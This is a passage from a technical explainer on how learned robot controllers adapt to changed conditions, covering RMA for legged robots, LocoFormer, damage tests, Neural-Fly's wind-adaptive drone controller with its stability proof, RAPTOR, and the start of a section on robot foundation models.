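In practice, engineers can only estimate the success rate in each environment from a limited number of runs. Schnitzer and colleagues replace each rate with a cautious lower limit and allow for the small chance that some of these limits are wrong, which loosens the bound. In their simulated drone example, with 300 test environments and up to a million runs in each, they can be 99% confident that the policy reaches its target safely with a probability of at least 0.71 in all but 2.7% of weather conditions. In 1,000 new environments, the success rate fell below 0.71 in only 0.3%. This result is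 well within the guarantee, but a drone that may fail 29% of the time is hardly safe. If engineers ignore the ten worst test environments, they may be able to guarantee a higher success rate, but the 2.7% bound rises to 7.5%.

If this method were applied to 300 random plates and about 15 were greasy, policy A's lowest success rate would be about 20%, a weakness that the average would not show.

The bound is valid only if the new environment comes from the same distribution as the test environments. For OpenAI's hand, engineers could draw 300 new simulated hands and obtain a bound for the next simulated hand. That bound would not cover the real hand, because its fingertips deform and its screw holes catch the edges of the block, and the 2018 simulator included neither effect. To get a bound for real hands, they would have to test a random sample of real hands. Schnitzer and colleagues mention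 testing in real conditions as an option for the drone, where each day outdoors brings a new sample of weather, although a sample taken in summer gives no guarantee for winter.

### Measuring the machine or widening the ranges

OpenAI also tested how much a more accurate simulator helps. Akkaya and colleagues added the tendons that link the joints of each finger, then adjusted the simulated hand until it moved like the real one did in recordings. On a simplified Rubik's cube, the average number of face turns on the real hand rose from 4.8 to 14.3. Automatically set ranges had produced a similar gain on the block, from an average of 2.7 targets to 13.3. The tasks differed and each figure comes from ten trials, so these results don't show which method is better. OpenAI combined the two, starting the ranges from measured values. The cube itself is too intricate to model accurately, so they calibrated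 it only roughly and relied on variation.

Dexterous manipulation has since moved towards everyday use more slowly than walking. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports widespread industrial use of walking robots trained in simulation but calls the same approach to manipulation within the hand "challenging and not fully addressed". It attributes the difficulty to poor touch sensors and poor motor models. Its remedy combines simulated touch, a measured relation between motor current and torque, and a motor model that retains some uncertainty. *DexMani* (2026) reduces each touch reading to contact or no contact, which is easier to simulate. Its policy rotates objects on a real robot hand without further training.

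Setting the randomisation ranges still takes judgement. According to *DexSim2Real* (2026), DeXtreme, a successor to OpenAI's work, needed extensive manual tuning of its ranges, and a later project, DrEureka, had a language model propose them. *Beyond Binary* (2026) varies a peg's mass only between 30 and 40 grams when the hand inserts it into a hole, but varies a ball's mass between 50 and 250 grams for a balancing task.

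Several recent projects first match the simulation to the real system and then vary what remains uncertain. *Ego2Real* (2026) fits the simulated hand to the real one, then randomises the command delay, joint offsets and the coupling between joints to cover the remaining mismatch. It also varies the physical properties of the hand and object. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aligns its simulated cameras with the real ones before varying them slightly, and finds that variation in physics and appearance significantly improves results on the real robot. The paper leaves open whether narrower or wider ranges would work better.

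Measuring first makes sense for a new hand in known condition, because the policy need not allow for variation in parameters that engineers can measure precisely. But measurements go out of date as tendons stretch and technicians replace parts. The 2018 policy's drop from 13 targets to 2 suggests how far performance can fall as a result. The policies trained with wide automatic ranges did well on the modified hand without anyone retuning the ranges to fit it.

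## Walking robots that estimate terrain, load and damage as they move

OpenAI's policy had to handle a cube for several seconds before its memory revealed the cube's size. A robot that walks from dry pavement onto ice may fall sooner. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) proposed a much-copied method for this problem, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), which adds a separate network that estimates current conditions from the last half second of movement. They tested it on Unitree's A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms and has three motors in each leg. The robot walked without cameras, sensing only its joint angles and speeds, the tilt of its body and which feet touched the ground.

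### How the estimator learns

A simulator gives engineers access to quantities that a real robot cannot measure directly, such as the friction under its feet. Researchers call these quantities privileged information. In RMA's first training phase, the policy receives them in compressed form. The simulator supplies a vector e of 17 numbers: the strength of each of the 12 motors, three numbers for the load and its position, the friction, and the height of the terrain under the feet. A network μ compresses e into a vector z of eight numbers. The policy π combines z with the state x and its own previous command to choose the next command u, a target angle for each joint:

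z[t] = μ(e[t])

u[t] = π(x[t], u[t−1], z[t])

Reinforcement learning trains the networks μ and π together over 1.2 billion simulated steps. The score rewards walking forwards at up to 0.35 metres per second and penalizes effort, hard landings and slipping feet. Because both networks are trained on this score, z mostly holds information that affects how the robot should walk.

Nobody can supply e on the real robot. In the second phase the policy therefore stays fixed, and another network, φ, learns to estimate z from the previous 50 states and commands:

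ẑ[t] = φ(x[t−50], u[t−50], …, x[t−1], u[t−1])

The simulator still provides the correct z, so training can minimize the squared error ‖ẑ[t] − z[t]‖². The history contains the information needed to estimate z because joints never move exactly as commanded, and the gap depends on the conditions. Under a heavy load, for example, the knees bend further than commanded.

Kumar and colleagues had the simulated robot walk using φ's estimates of z from the start, when they were still random, and recorded the correct z alongside. If φ had learned only from a robot walking with the correct z, its training data would have contained only good walking, and its estimates would probably have been poor as soon as the real robot stumbled.

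On the real robot, the policy π runs 100 times a second and the estimator φ runs ten times a second, so π always uses the latest estimate, ẑ. The weights of both networks stay fixed and only ẑ changes, so ẑ plays much the same role as the self-adjusting gain in an older adaptive controller.

### Results in simulation and on the real robot

Kumar and colleagues first tested the method in simulation, under conditions that slightly exceeded the training ranges and changed about once a second. RMA succeeded in 73.5% of attempts. The same policy succeeded in 76.2% when it received the correct z, so estimation errors lowered the success rate by less than three percentage points. A policy trained with ordinary domain randomisation, without z, succeeded in 62.4%. Estimating all 17 numbers in e directly led to success in 56.5%.

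On the real robot, they reported these success rates for RMA:

| Test | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Sand, mud, dirt and tall vegetation | 100% |
| Foam mattress and uneven foam | 100% |
| Oily plastic sheet, with plastic wrapped around the feet | 90% |
| Step down of 15 cm | 80% |
| Piles of cement and pebbles | 80% |
| Stairs down on a hiking trail | 70% |

The simulated training terrain included no stairs or soft ground. With RMA, the robot also carried loads of up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate, although the heaviest load in training was 6 kilograms. With the manufacturer's controller, which was rated for 5 kilograms, the robot started to sag at about 8 kilograms and could not cross the uneven foam. When RMA ran with its estimator switched off, the robot rarely fell under loads above 8 kilograms, but it stopped moving forwards.

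The indoor figures come from five trials each, or two where a method failed badly. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%. Switching off the estimator is also a weak comparison, because the policy was trained to rely on a good z. In simulation, the policy with its estimator off had a success rate of 52.1%, ten points lower than the policy trained without z. RMA and ordinary domain randomisation differed by about 11 points in simulation. Kumar and colleagues did not measure this difference on the real robot, to avoid damaging the hardware.

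### The cost of delay

When a robot steps onto a new surface, its recent history still comes from the old one. If the history covers a time T and the robot walks at speed v, it covers a distance

d = v·T

before the history consists only of the new surface. With half a second of history and a speed of 1 metre per second, that is half a metre. Because φ updates only every 0.1 seconds, it can take another 10 centimetres before the policy receives an estimate based entirely on the new surface. At the 0.35 metres per second for which RMA was trained, the two distances add up to about 21 centimetres.

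The estimate starts to change earlier than that. After 0.1 seconds, a fifth of the history comes from the new surface, and a few readings may be enough to reveal a violent slip. The estimator was also trained on mixed histories, because the simulator changed the conditions about every 2.5 seconds. When Kumar and colleagues threw a 5-kilogram sandbag onto the walking robot, its body dipped, the estimate jumped and the robot recovered its height.

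Until the estimate has changed, the policy has to keep the robot upright with the wrong z. A body supported only along a line between two feet tends to tip over. If its centre of mass is at height h and nothing corrects the lean, a small deviation grows from rest as

x(t) = x(0)·cosh(t·√(g/h))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For h = 0.3 metres, the deviation grows almost ninefold in half a second. The estimator is therefore too slow to save the robot's balance by itself. The policy has to do that with its 100 corrections a second, while the estimator gradually adjusts how it walks.

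Shortening the history would reduce the delay but make the estimates noisier. If the readings were independent, halving their number would increase the random error by about 41%. Li, Ai and colleagues tested this trade-off in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), using a similar estimator on a newer Unitree robot, the Go2. The estimator's accuracy improved until the history was about one second long, but they chose 0.4 seconds as a compromise.

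### Different causes with the same history

Some conditions cannot be told apart by how the robot moves. A robot with motors at 90% strength moves much like one that is 11% heavier with motors at full strength. Confusing the two is harmless if the same commands suit both, and this ambiguity is one reason estimating z works better than estimating all of e.

Friction is a more dangerous case. A foot slips only when the horizontal force on it exceeds the friction coefficient times the load it carries. Suppose a robot walks gently and its feet never push sideways with more than 0.2 times their load. Wet tiles with a friction coefficient of 0.3 and dry concrete with 0.9 then produce the same history. If both were equally common in training, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is 0.6, which is wrong for both floors. When the user asks for a sharp turn that needs a push of 0.5 times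 the load, the policy tries it, and the robot slips on the tiles. (This treats z as if it were the friction coefficient itself, but the same averaging happens with eight numbers.)

In *Learning to See Physical Properties with Active Sensing Motor Policies*, Margolis, Fu and colleagues (2023) observed a version of the conflict between control and probing that Feldbaum described in 1960. In their simulations, a policy that used friction estimates walked better than one that did not, but its estimates were less accurate. They suggest that a robot that adapts well slips less and therefore learns less about the floor. RMA's score penalizes slipping feet, so it also favors walking that reveals less about the floor.

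The solution was to reward the robot for accurate estimates as well. It learned to drag or swipe a foot along the ground. On real grass, gravel, dirt and pavement, its estimates came much closer to measured friction than those of the ordinary policy. Probing isn't always necessary. *Identifying Terrain Physical Parameters from Vision* (2024) cites earlier work in which a walking robot estimated friction when it stepped onto a slippery platform, without any special movement.

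Margolis and colleagues then used the estimates to train a network that predicts friction from camera images. This lets a robot respond to a surface before stepping on it, which avoids the delay. But the prediction depends on appearance, and a thin film of oil or ice may not be visible.

Two-legged robots suffer more from poor estimates because they fall more easily. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (Kumar, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied RMA to Cassie, a life-sized two-legged robot. Even with about two seconds of history, the estimation error stayed too high, and performance dropped significantly when the policy had to use the estimates. The researchers added a third training phase, in which the estimator stays fixed and the policy learns to walk with its imperfect output. They considered this phase critical for reliable walking on the real robot, but in one simulated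 test it reduced the forward speed error by only about 6% compared with plain RMA.

Other researchers change the information used in the first phase. According to *RAIWAY* (2026), a later method trains the policy and the estimator together and keeps z predictable from the history. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) gives the first policy only quantities that the final policy can infer. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) replaces the estimates on a humanoid with a single z shared by all environments, and favours this over its own version of RMA. None of these changes can recover information that is missing from the history. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) concludes that the robot then needs either another sensor or a cautious response that works in all the possible cases.

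### Unfamiliar conditions and the lack of a proof

The estimator turns any half second of data into eight numbers, ẑ, with no margin of error. RMA's training varied motor strength only between 90% and 110%. If a motor failed completely, the estimator might produce a ẑ that matches a heavy load or a slippery floor, and the policy would adjust for that instead. The successful trials with 12 kilograms show that an estimate can still be useful well outside the training range, but nothing in the controller's output distinguishes those cases from the ones in which it will fail.

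RMA also has no stability proof. The proof for the small robot's adaptive gain relied on simple equations, whereas RMA has two neural networks in the loop, and the robot's equations of motion change whenever a foot lands. A low average estimation error in simulation doesn't rule out a harmful cycle in which a wrong estimate causes an odd gait, which causes another wrong estimate. Training on histories produced with the estimator's own output makes such cycles less likely but doesn't set a limit on them.

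In one respect, RMA is less exposed to noise than an adaptive gain that can only rise. Its estimate depends only on the last half second of data, so an error can last longer than that only by affecting how the robot moves.

### Longer memory and altered bodies

Half a second may be enough to recognize a heavy load, but a robot with a broken leg has to find a different way of walking. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained *LocoFormer*, a policy for such changes, at the company Skild AI. It has no separate estimator. Instead, a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, directly uses up to about 18 seconds of history.

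The training used about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some on wheels, and widely varying masses, motor settings and joint limits. It took about 500 times as much computation as training a policy for one robot. After a fall, the simulated robot started again with its memory intact, and the score covered all the attempts. The policy could therefore score higher by using a failed attempt to do better in the next one.

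In simulation, Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, it averaged 0.96, or 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Policies trained specifically for each robot averaged 0.99. A policy that received the exact build of each robot but had a memory of only 64 steps, a little over a second, averaged 0.78. Long memory alone was not enough, since an older type of recurrent network trained in the same way reached only 0.37.

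They also altered real robots:

- They locked one knee of a walking Go2. It tipped forwards at first, then shifted its weight onto the other three legs and walked after 2 to 3 seconds.
- They locked the wheels of a rolling robot, which switched to walking and went back to rolling when the wheels were released.
- They attached stilts to a robot's legs. After a few unsteady steps it walked stably.
- They cut off a robot's lower legs. It stepped on the spot for 7 to 8 seconds before it began to move forwards with large swings of its thighs.
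- They ran a robot on two legs without ankle motors. It fell in the first attempt and walked stably in the third.

The demonstrations are impressive, but Liu and colleagues don't report how often they tried each one or how often it failed. Training did not include a locked knee, but it did vary joint limits, and a locked knee resembles a joint with very narrow limits. The time needed to adapt is also a practical problem. Adapting to the locked knee took 2 to 3 seconds, during which a robot walking at 1 metre per second would travel 2 to 3 metres. A robot that has to fall before it can walk is also a hazard on stairs or near people.

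### Damage tests by other groups

Li and colleagues, who work at different institutions, provide trial counts. They used RMA's two-part design on the Go2, which weighs 15.7 kilograms, but their estimator predicts physical quantities such as the range of each joint and the mass of the trunk. Engineers can read these estimates during a test, which is impossible with RMA's z. In ten trials per condition, they restricted the joints of the front right leg by software or put battery packs on the robot's back. Their published scores are relative to the best result, an 80% success rate, and correspond to these values:

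| Change to the robot | Success without estimates | Success with estimates | Average time to failure, without and with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leg limited to 30% of its range | 20% | 80% | 5 s and 13 s |
| Leg limited to 10% of its range | 0% | 30% | 2 s and 4 s |
| Load of 2.5 kg | 30% | 70% | 6 s and 12 s |
| Load of 5 kg | 0% | 50% | 4 s and 10 s |

Estimates helped in every condition. With ten trials each, chance could explain either the difference for the 10% leg limit or the one for the 2.5-kilogram load, but it is unlikely to explain the other two. The policy without estimates received the description of an undamaged, unloaded robot, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one in RMA's real trials.

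The results support the general approach but are far more modest than those of 2021. The A1 carried a load equal to its own weight with a high success rate, while the Go2 failed in half of its trials with a third of its weight, which was well within its training range. The studies differ in their robots, training scores and definitions of failure; Li and colleagues also counted a trial as failed if a joint moved too fast.

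In simulation, they also compared their method with a policy that, like LocoFormer, maps history directly to commands, and their method generally did better. But they trained that policy themselves, so the result is weak evidence about LocoFormer, which was trained on 100,000 robots and has a long memory.

Other groups have focused on faults. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) describes an older approach that searches a collection of precomputed behaviours after the robot is damaged. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) combines several expert networks to handle faults as severe as the loss of both hind legs, which forces the robot to drag its body.

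*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini et al., 2026) studies sudden motor failures on Kyon, a 68-kilogram four-legged robot. Heavy robots cannot recover with quick, small steps as easily as light ones, so the policy also controls how often the robot steps. Knee failures were generally the hardest to handle and often made the simulated robot switch to walking on three legs. After a hip failure, the damaged leg could still help with balance.

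Gravina and colleagues found that giving their estimator one previous reading, 0.02 seconds old, brought most of the improvement, and that longer histories added little. A dead motor can probably be detected quickly because the joint stops following its commands. But part of the improvement may have nothing to do with recognizing the fault, because two successive readings are also enough to calculate joint speeds, which the policy did not receive directly. In simulation, the robot coped with failures on stairs and ramps, where the policy received the true terrain height with a little noise added. The real robot had no such terrain data. It was shown walking on flat ground after a knee motor lost power, but no success rate was given.

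## Neural-Fly and a stability proof for a drone in changing wind

RMA and LocoFormer adapt within seconds, but nobody has proved that they keep a robot stable while doing so. Flight in wind is simpler in that a drone has no feet that land and lift off, so its equations of motion do not switch several times a second. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, combined a neural network with an adaptive law and proved a limit on how far the drone strays from its planned path. They tested it on a four-propeller drone (a quadrotor) that weighed 2.6 kilograms, measured 85 centimetres across and used a standard flight controller.

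### Splitting the wind force

In one direction, and leaving out gravity, the drone obeys

m·v′ = u + f(x, w)

where m is its mass, v its velocity and u the force that the controller requests from the propellers. The designers don't know f, the force of the air, which depends on the drone's own motion x and on the wind w. Neural-Fly approximates it as a product:

f(x, w) ≈ φ(x)·a(w)

The features φ depend only on what the drone is doing, and the coefficients a depend only on the wind. (Here a is no longer the small robot's parameter.) A neural network learns φ before the flight and then stays fixed, while the controller estimates a during the flight.

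A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose a drone flies at speed v into a headwind w, and drag grows with the square of the airspeed:

c·(v + w)² = c·v² + 2cw·v + cw²

The features are v², v and 1, and the coefficients are c, 2cw and cw². If the drone flies back and forth at up to 2 metres per second in a steady wind of 8 metres per second, the drag swings between 36c and 100c every few seconds, but the coefficients stay at c, 16c and 64c. A controller that estimates the force directly always lags behind it, whereas one that uses the features only has to estimate three constants.

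The air around four spinning propellers is more complicated, so Neural-Fly learns its features from data. The network takes the drone's velocity, attitude and motor commands and outputs four features. Each of the three directions has its own four coefficients, twelve in all. O'Connell and colleagues prove that a product of features and coefficients can approximate any sufficiently smooth force as closely as desired, given enough features.

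### Training features that do not depend on the wind

The drone flew random paths for two minutes in each of six constant winds, from still air to 6.1 metres per second. This gave 12 minutes of data, or 36,000 measurements. For each one, the researchers calculated the acceleration, subtracted the forces they could explain and recorded the rest as the force of the air, y. Training then took five minutes on a desktop computer. It repeated these steps:

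1. The program picks one of the six winds and draws two separate batches of its data.
2. On one batch, it calculates the coefficients a that best fit the current features.
3. On the other batch, it adjusts the network so that φ·a predicts the force better.

The program tests the coefficients on data it did not use to fit them, so the network learns features that let quickly fitted coefficients work on new data. Researchers call this approach meta-learning.

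A drone leans into the wind, so its attitude indicates which wind it is in. The network could therefore learn to predict a strong wind force whenever the drone leans strongly, and leave the coefficients the same in all six winds. This shortcut would fit the training data well, but a drone also leans in still air when it accelerates, and the network would then predict a wind force that isn't there.

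To prevent this, O'Connell and colleagues trained a second network, h, to guess from the features alone which of the six winds a measurement came from. The features then have to minimize

‖y − φ(x)·a‖² − α·loss(h(φ(x)), k)

where k is the true wind and the loss is large when h guesses badly. The minus sign rewards features that leave h guessing, so information about the wind has to go into the coefficients. With α = 0.1, this adversarial term reduced the prediction error on paths the network had not trained on. O'Connell and colleagues recommend keeping α small, because a high value can make the predictions worse.

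### The adaptation law

In flight, the controller requests

u = (force needed for the planned motion) − K·s − φ·â

Here â is the current estimate of the coefficients, so φ·â cancels the expected wind force. The term s = e′ + Λ·e combines the velocity error e′ and the position error e. If s goes to zero, e does too. The fixed gain K acts to reduce s regardless of the estimate.

With a single direction and a single feature, the coefficient changes according to

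â′ = −λ·â − (P·φ/R)·(φ·â − y) + P·φ·s

The middle term corrects the prediction error by adjusting â so that the predicted force φ·â moves towards the measured force y. R is the expected measurement noise, and a larger R gives measurements less weight. P sets the speed of adaptation. The controller raises P while a coefficient is uncertain and lowers it as data come in.

The last term responds to the tracking error, s. If the drone drifts downwind because the controller has underestimated the wind, this term raises the estimate even if the force measurement is poor.

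The regularisation term, −λ·â, is a form of leakage that pulls the estimate towards zero. Leakage does much less harm here than it did to the small robot, because the fixed gain K stabilizes the drone and the coefficients only cancel wind. The flights used λ = 0.01, at which a coefficient that receives no new information halves in about 70 seconds.

The proof again uses an energy-like quantity. Write ã = â − a for the estimation error, d for the part of the force that the features cannot represent with any coefficients, and n for the total error of the measured force, y − φ·a. With P held constant for simplicity, take

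V = m·s²/2 + ã²/(2P)

Its rate of change works out as

V′ = −K·s² − (λ/P + φ²/R)·ã² + s·d + ã·(φ·n/R − (λ·a + a′)/P)

The wind estimate affects the drone through the term −φ·ã·s, which the tracking term in the adaptation law cancels by contributing exactly +φ·ã·s. O'Connell and colleagues include the tracking term because without it, the estimator and the controller could in principle amplify each other's errors. The two squared terms always reduce V. The other terms can increase it, but they grow only in proportion to the errors, so the squared terms outweigh them once the errors are large enough. Even if φ is zero for a while and the drone learns nothing, λ keeps the second squared term in place, so the proof does not need persistent excitation.

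### What the theorem promises

For the full controller, the theorem says that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

the highest value over time of C₁·‖d‖ + C₂·‖ε‖ + C₃·(λ·‖a‖ + ‖a′‖)

where ε is the measurement noise and a′ is how fast the coefficients change, which depends on how fast the wind changes. Mathematicians call the region within this distance a ball. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants that depend on the drone, the features and the gains. In a constant wind, with perfect features, no noise and λ = 0, the ball would shrink to a point.

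The constants are finite, but O'Connell and colleagues don't calculate them for their drone, so we can't tell from the theorem whether the ball measures five centimetres or five metres. We also learn little from it about the moment a sudden gust hits, because a′ is then extremely large. If the wind is steady afterwards, the error decays again from wherever the gust pushed the drone.

An operator can check some of the assumptions more easily than others:

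| The proof assumes that | Can an operator check this? |
| --- | --- |
| The planned path has limited speed and acceleration | Yes, before take-off |
| The mass in the equations is correct | Yes, with a scale |
| The propellers deliver the requested force at once | Partly, from logs of delays and motor commands |
| Errors in the measured force are limited | Partly, in test flights |
| The features fit the current wind with a limited error d | Not in advance |
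| The wind changes at a limited speed | Not in advance |

The assumption about the propellers was not quite true even in the laboratory. Computing and communication took 15 to 30 milliseconds, and the drone needs further time to tilt before it can push sideways. The theorem also sets no upper limit on the wind, but the motors' thrust is limited. This drone's maximum thrust is 2.2 times its weight, so without losing height it can push sideways with a force of at most √(2.2² − 1), or about 2, times its weight. O'Connell and colleagues say that flight near such limits needs further research.

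The error d matters most when the weather differs from the training data. An operator cannot know d before the flight, but the drone can compare φ·â with the measured force in flight. A large, persistent gap would be a good reason to land, although noise or coefficients that have not yet settled could also cause it.

### Results in the wind tunnel

The drone flew a figure-eight, 2.5 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall, in front of a wall of 1,296 fans. The table shows the average position error over six laps, in centimetres. The features were learned from data collected in winds of up to 6.1 metres per second, so the three columns on the right show results for winds beyond the training range.

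| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed gains with an integral term | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly without learned features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, features from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
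| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The integral term adds up past errors and can correct only for the average wind. L1 adaptive control and INDI (incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion) estimate the force directly. They respond faster but still lag behind the true force, and engineers can reduce the lag only by letting in more noise. Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every wind. Its error was between 22% and 43% lower than that of the version without learned features, and because both use the same adaptation law, this reduction comes from the network.

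Neural-Fly still worked at twice the highest wind speed in its training data, but its lead over INDI shrank from 54% in still air to 14% at 12.1 metres per second. The predicted forces also matched the measurements less closely in strong wind. This fits the theorem, in which a larger d means a larger ball.

The varying wind was an easier test than irregular gusts would be. It rose and fell smoothly every 6.28 seconds, the same time as a lap, so the drone met nearly the same wind at the same point of every lap. O'Connell and colleagues also flew the drone outdoors using GPS, with an average error of 7.5 centimetres, but the wind never exceeded 4.9 metres per second. In another demonstration, the drone flew through gates with about 10 centimetres to spare, also in winds below 5 metres per second. At 12.1 metres per second, the average error alone would have used up most of that margin.

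The learned features transferred well between drones. The other drone, an Intel Aero, weighed a little over half as much as the test drone and had a different frame. Errors with its features were only 8% to 19% larger than with features from the test drone, and the controller using them still outperformed every controller without learned features. However, only the features, φ, came from the Intel Aero, and the engineers still supplied the correct mass and tuned the gains for the test drone.

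### RAPTOR, a policy that adapts without a proof

In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) aimed to train a single policy that could fly almost any quadrotor without anyone measuring or tuning it. They generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors, with masses from 20 grams to 5 kilograms and a maximum thrust of 1.5 to 5 times their weight, and used reinforcement learning to train a separate teacher policy for each one. They then trained a single student network to give the same motor commands as each quadrotor's teacher. The student's input did not identify the quadrotor, so the network had to infer this from what happened after its previous commands.

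The student network has only 2,084 weights and a memory of 16 numbers, small enough for the cheapest flight computers. Its weights stay fixed in flight and only the memory changes, as in OpenAI's robot hand. A simple formula could accurately predict the thrust-to-weight ratio from the memory alone.

Eschmann and colleagues flew the policy on ten real quadrotors weighing 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. On a figure-eight with 5.5-second laps, the root-mean-square error ranged from 17 to 29 centimetres. On one of the smallest drones, the Crazyflie, it was 19 centimetres, compared with 17 for a policy trained only for that drone. These errors are much larger than Neural-Fly's, but the two groups flew different paths on different drones. RAPTOR also receives no information about where the path goes next, which Eschmann and colleagues consider its main limitation in fast flight.

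They then disturbed the drones in several ways:

- They hit a hovering drone from below so hard that it tilted by more than 90 degrees. It lost height and recovered.
- They rested a tool on top of a flying drone, which adjusted to the weight and returned to its height.
- They replaced one, two and then three of the two-blade propellers with three-blade ones. The drone still followed its path, although every simulated quadrotor had four identical propellers.
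- They threw the policy in at the deep end by switching it on in mid-air at 4.5 metres per second, with an empty memory.
- They flew outdoors in a wind of about 7 metres per second with gusts of up to 10, and saw no sign of instability.
- They hung 1.2 kilograms of water bottles on a drone, which took it slightly over its specified payload. It could still hover.

Eschmann and colleagues report no success rates for these tests and no position errors for the windy flights, so their results in wind cannot be compared with Neural-Fly's. They also tested the policy in simulation on a quadrotor whose thrust was 12 times its weight, far outside the training range. The policy kept it stable but with a substantial error in height.

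Some of the real drones slowly bobbed up and down. The researchers reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity measurement by 10 to 30 milliseconds, and they reduced the bobbing by adding accelerometer data. A delay distorts how a drone appears to respond to its motors, so a policy that relies on velocity to identify the drone can misidentify it. Neural-Fly had delays of about the same length. Neither RAPTOR's training nor Neural-Fly's proof included delay, so its effect could only be measured in flight.

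### What the proof adds and what it costs

As long as the assumptions of Neural-Fly's theorem hold, the wind estimate cannot drift away and destabilize the drone, however long the flight lasts. Test flights are weak evidence of such long-term stability. RAPTOR learned from five-second sequences and has flown for several minutes at a time, until the battery was empty, without getting worse. But the small robot with a noisy sensor would have taken over an hour to drift into instability, so a few minutes of testing would not have revealed the problem. RAPTOR's type of network prevents the numbers in its memory from growing without limit, but nothing guarantees that they stay useful.

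Engineers can also use the theorem to identify where the remaining error comes from, and therefore whether better features, better sensors or faster adaptation would help. The size of the error in a strong wind has to be measured, and the average of 8.7 centimetres in wind of 12.1 metres per second comes from six laps in a wind tunnel.

Neural-Fly's stability proof covers only changes that act as an extra force on a drone of known mass whose motors can deliver what the controller commands. A propeller that differs from the other three also changes how the drone rotates, which Neural-Fly leaves to the standard flight controller. A drone knocked past 90 degrees cannot push upwards until it has turned back, so the proof's assumption about the motors fails during the recovery. In the reported tests, RAPTOR coped with mismatched propellers and recovered from such a knock. Neural-Fly's guarantee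 is worth having for a drone that inspects the same bridge every week, with a known mass and a limit on wind speed. RAPTOR is more useful for a workshop that flies whatever drones its customers bring in, but it has no such guarantee, so each new drone has to be tested.

According to *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026), RAPTOR is also restricted to flat, symmetric frames. However, two of RAPTOR's ten real drones were not symmetric. In that paper's simulations with more varied shapes, a general policy succeeded in 58% of cases, or 80% if it received a description of the frame. Policies trained separately for each drone reached 97%.

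### Later designs

Several groups have tried to loosen the structure that a stability proof requires while keeping the proof. He, Choudhary and Shi (2024), in *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for All-Layer DNN-Based Adaptive Control with Stability Guarantees*, regard Neural-Fly's fixed features as a fundamental limitation. Their controller adapts every layer of the network in flight, and they report stability guarantees for it. In real flights in strong, changing wind, it performed 19% to 39% better than a range of other adaptive controllers.

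Pries and Ryll (2025), in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, add the output of a neural network to a conventional controller that is already stable. The network's only feedback is the difference between the drone's predicted and actual states. If the model used for the prediction is exact, this difference comes only from outside disturbances. The network's commands cannot affect it, so they cannot create a destabilizing feedback loop, and any network of the permitted type leaves the drone stable. If the mass in the model is wrong, however, the commands also affect the difference. This closes the feedback loop, and Pries and Ryll say the designer must then limit how strongly the network reacts to the difference.

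Other adaptive drone controllers have no stability proof. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) describes a system that learns a correction to its simulator from the last two to five seconds of flight and retrains the policy every five seconds. A similar system in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) raised a drone's speed on a figure-eight from 2.2 to 7.2 metres per second. Both systems change the policy's weights, so nobody has tested the exact controller that is flying. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) gives no stability guarantee and warns that its controller may suffer from "bursting behavior" when conditions change rapidly. Bursting is a sudden spell of oscillation known from older adaptive controllers. The researchers did not observe it in their experiments.

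Adapting a controller in flight does not always improve its performance. In simulations for *MetaTune* (2026), a controller that adjusted its gains in flight reduced the error by about 40% at high speed in the strongest wind. At 2 metres per second, well-chosen fixed gains did as well, and in some weak winds slightly better. The choice of fixed gains also affects how well a learned controller compares with a conventional one. In *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026), learned policies outperformed a conventional controller in simulated turbulence, but the researchers attribute the conventional controller's failure to gains carried over from elsewhere and caution against concluding that learned policies beat well-tuned classical control. They did not test controllers that adapt in flight, and they suggest that the speed of adaptation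 may matter more than realistic wind in training.

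## Robot foundation models tested under changed cameras, positions and lighting

Neural-Fly and RAPTOR only keep a drone on its path, whereas a vision-language-action model is meant to do many jobs with a single network. It receives camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove", and it outputs the arm's next movements. Researchers also call these networks robot foundation models because engineers can adapt one trained network to many tasks. Their training uses no equations of motion that could support a stability proof, so evidence about their reliability comes from counting successes and failures.

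### Learning from demonstrations

People first steer a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images o, the instruction ℓ, the joint positions q and the commands a. In the simplest version, training then adjusts the weights so that the policy π reproduces these commands:

minimize over the weights: average of ‖π(o, ℓ, q) − a‖²

This is imitation learning. Unlike reinforcement learning, it involves no score for finishing the task, and the program never tries out its own commands.

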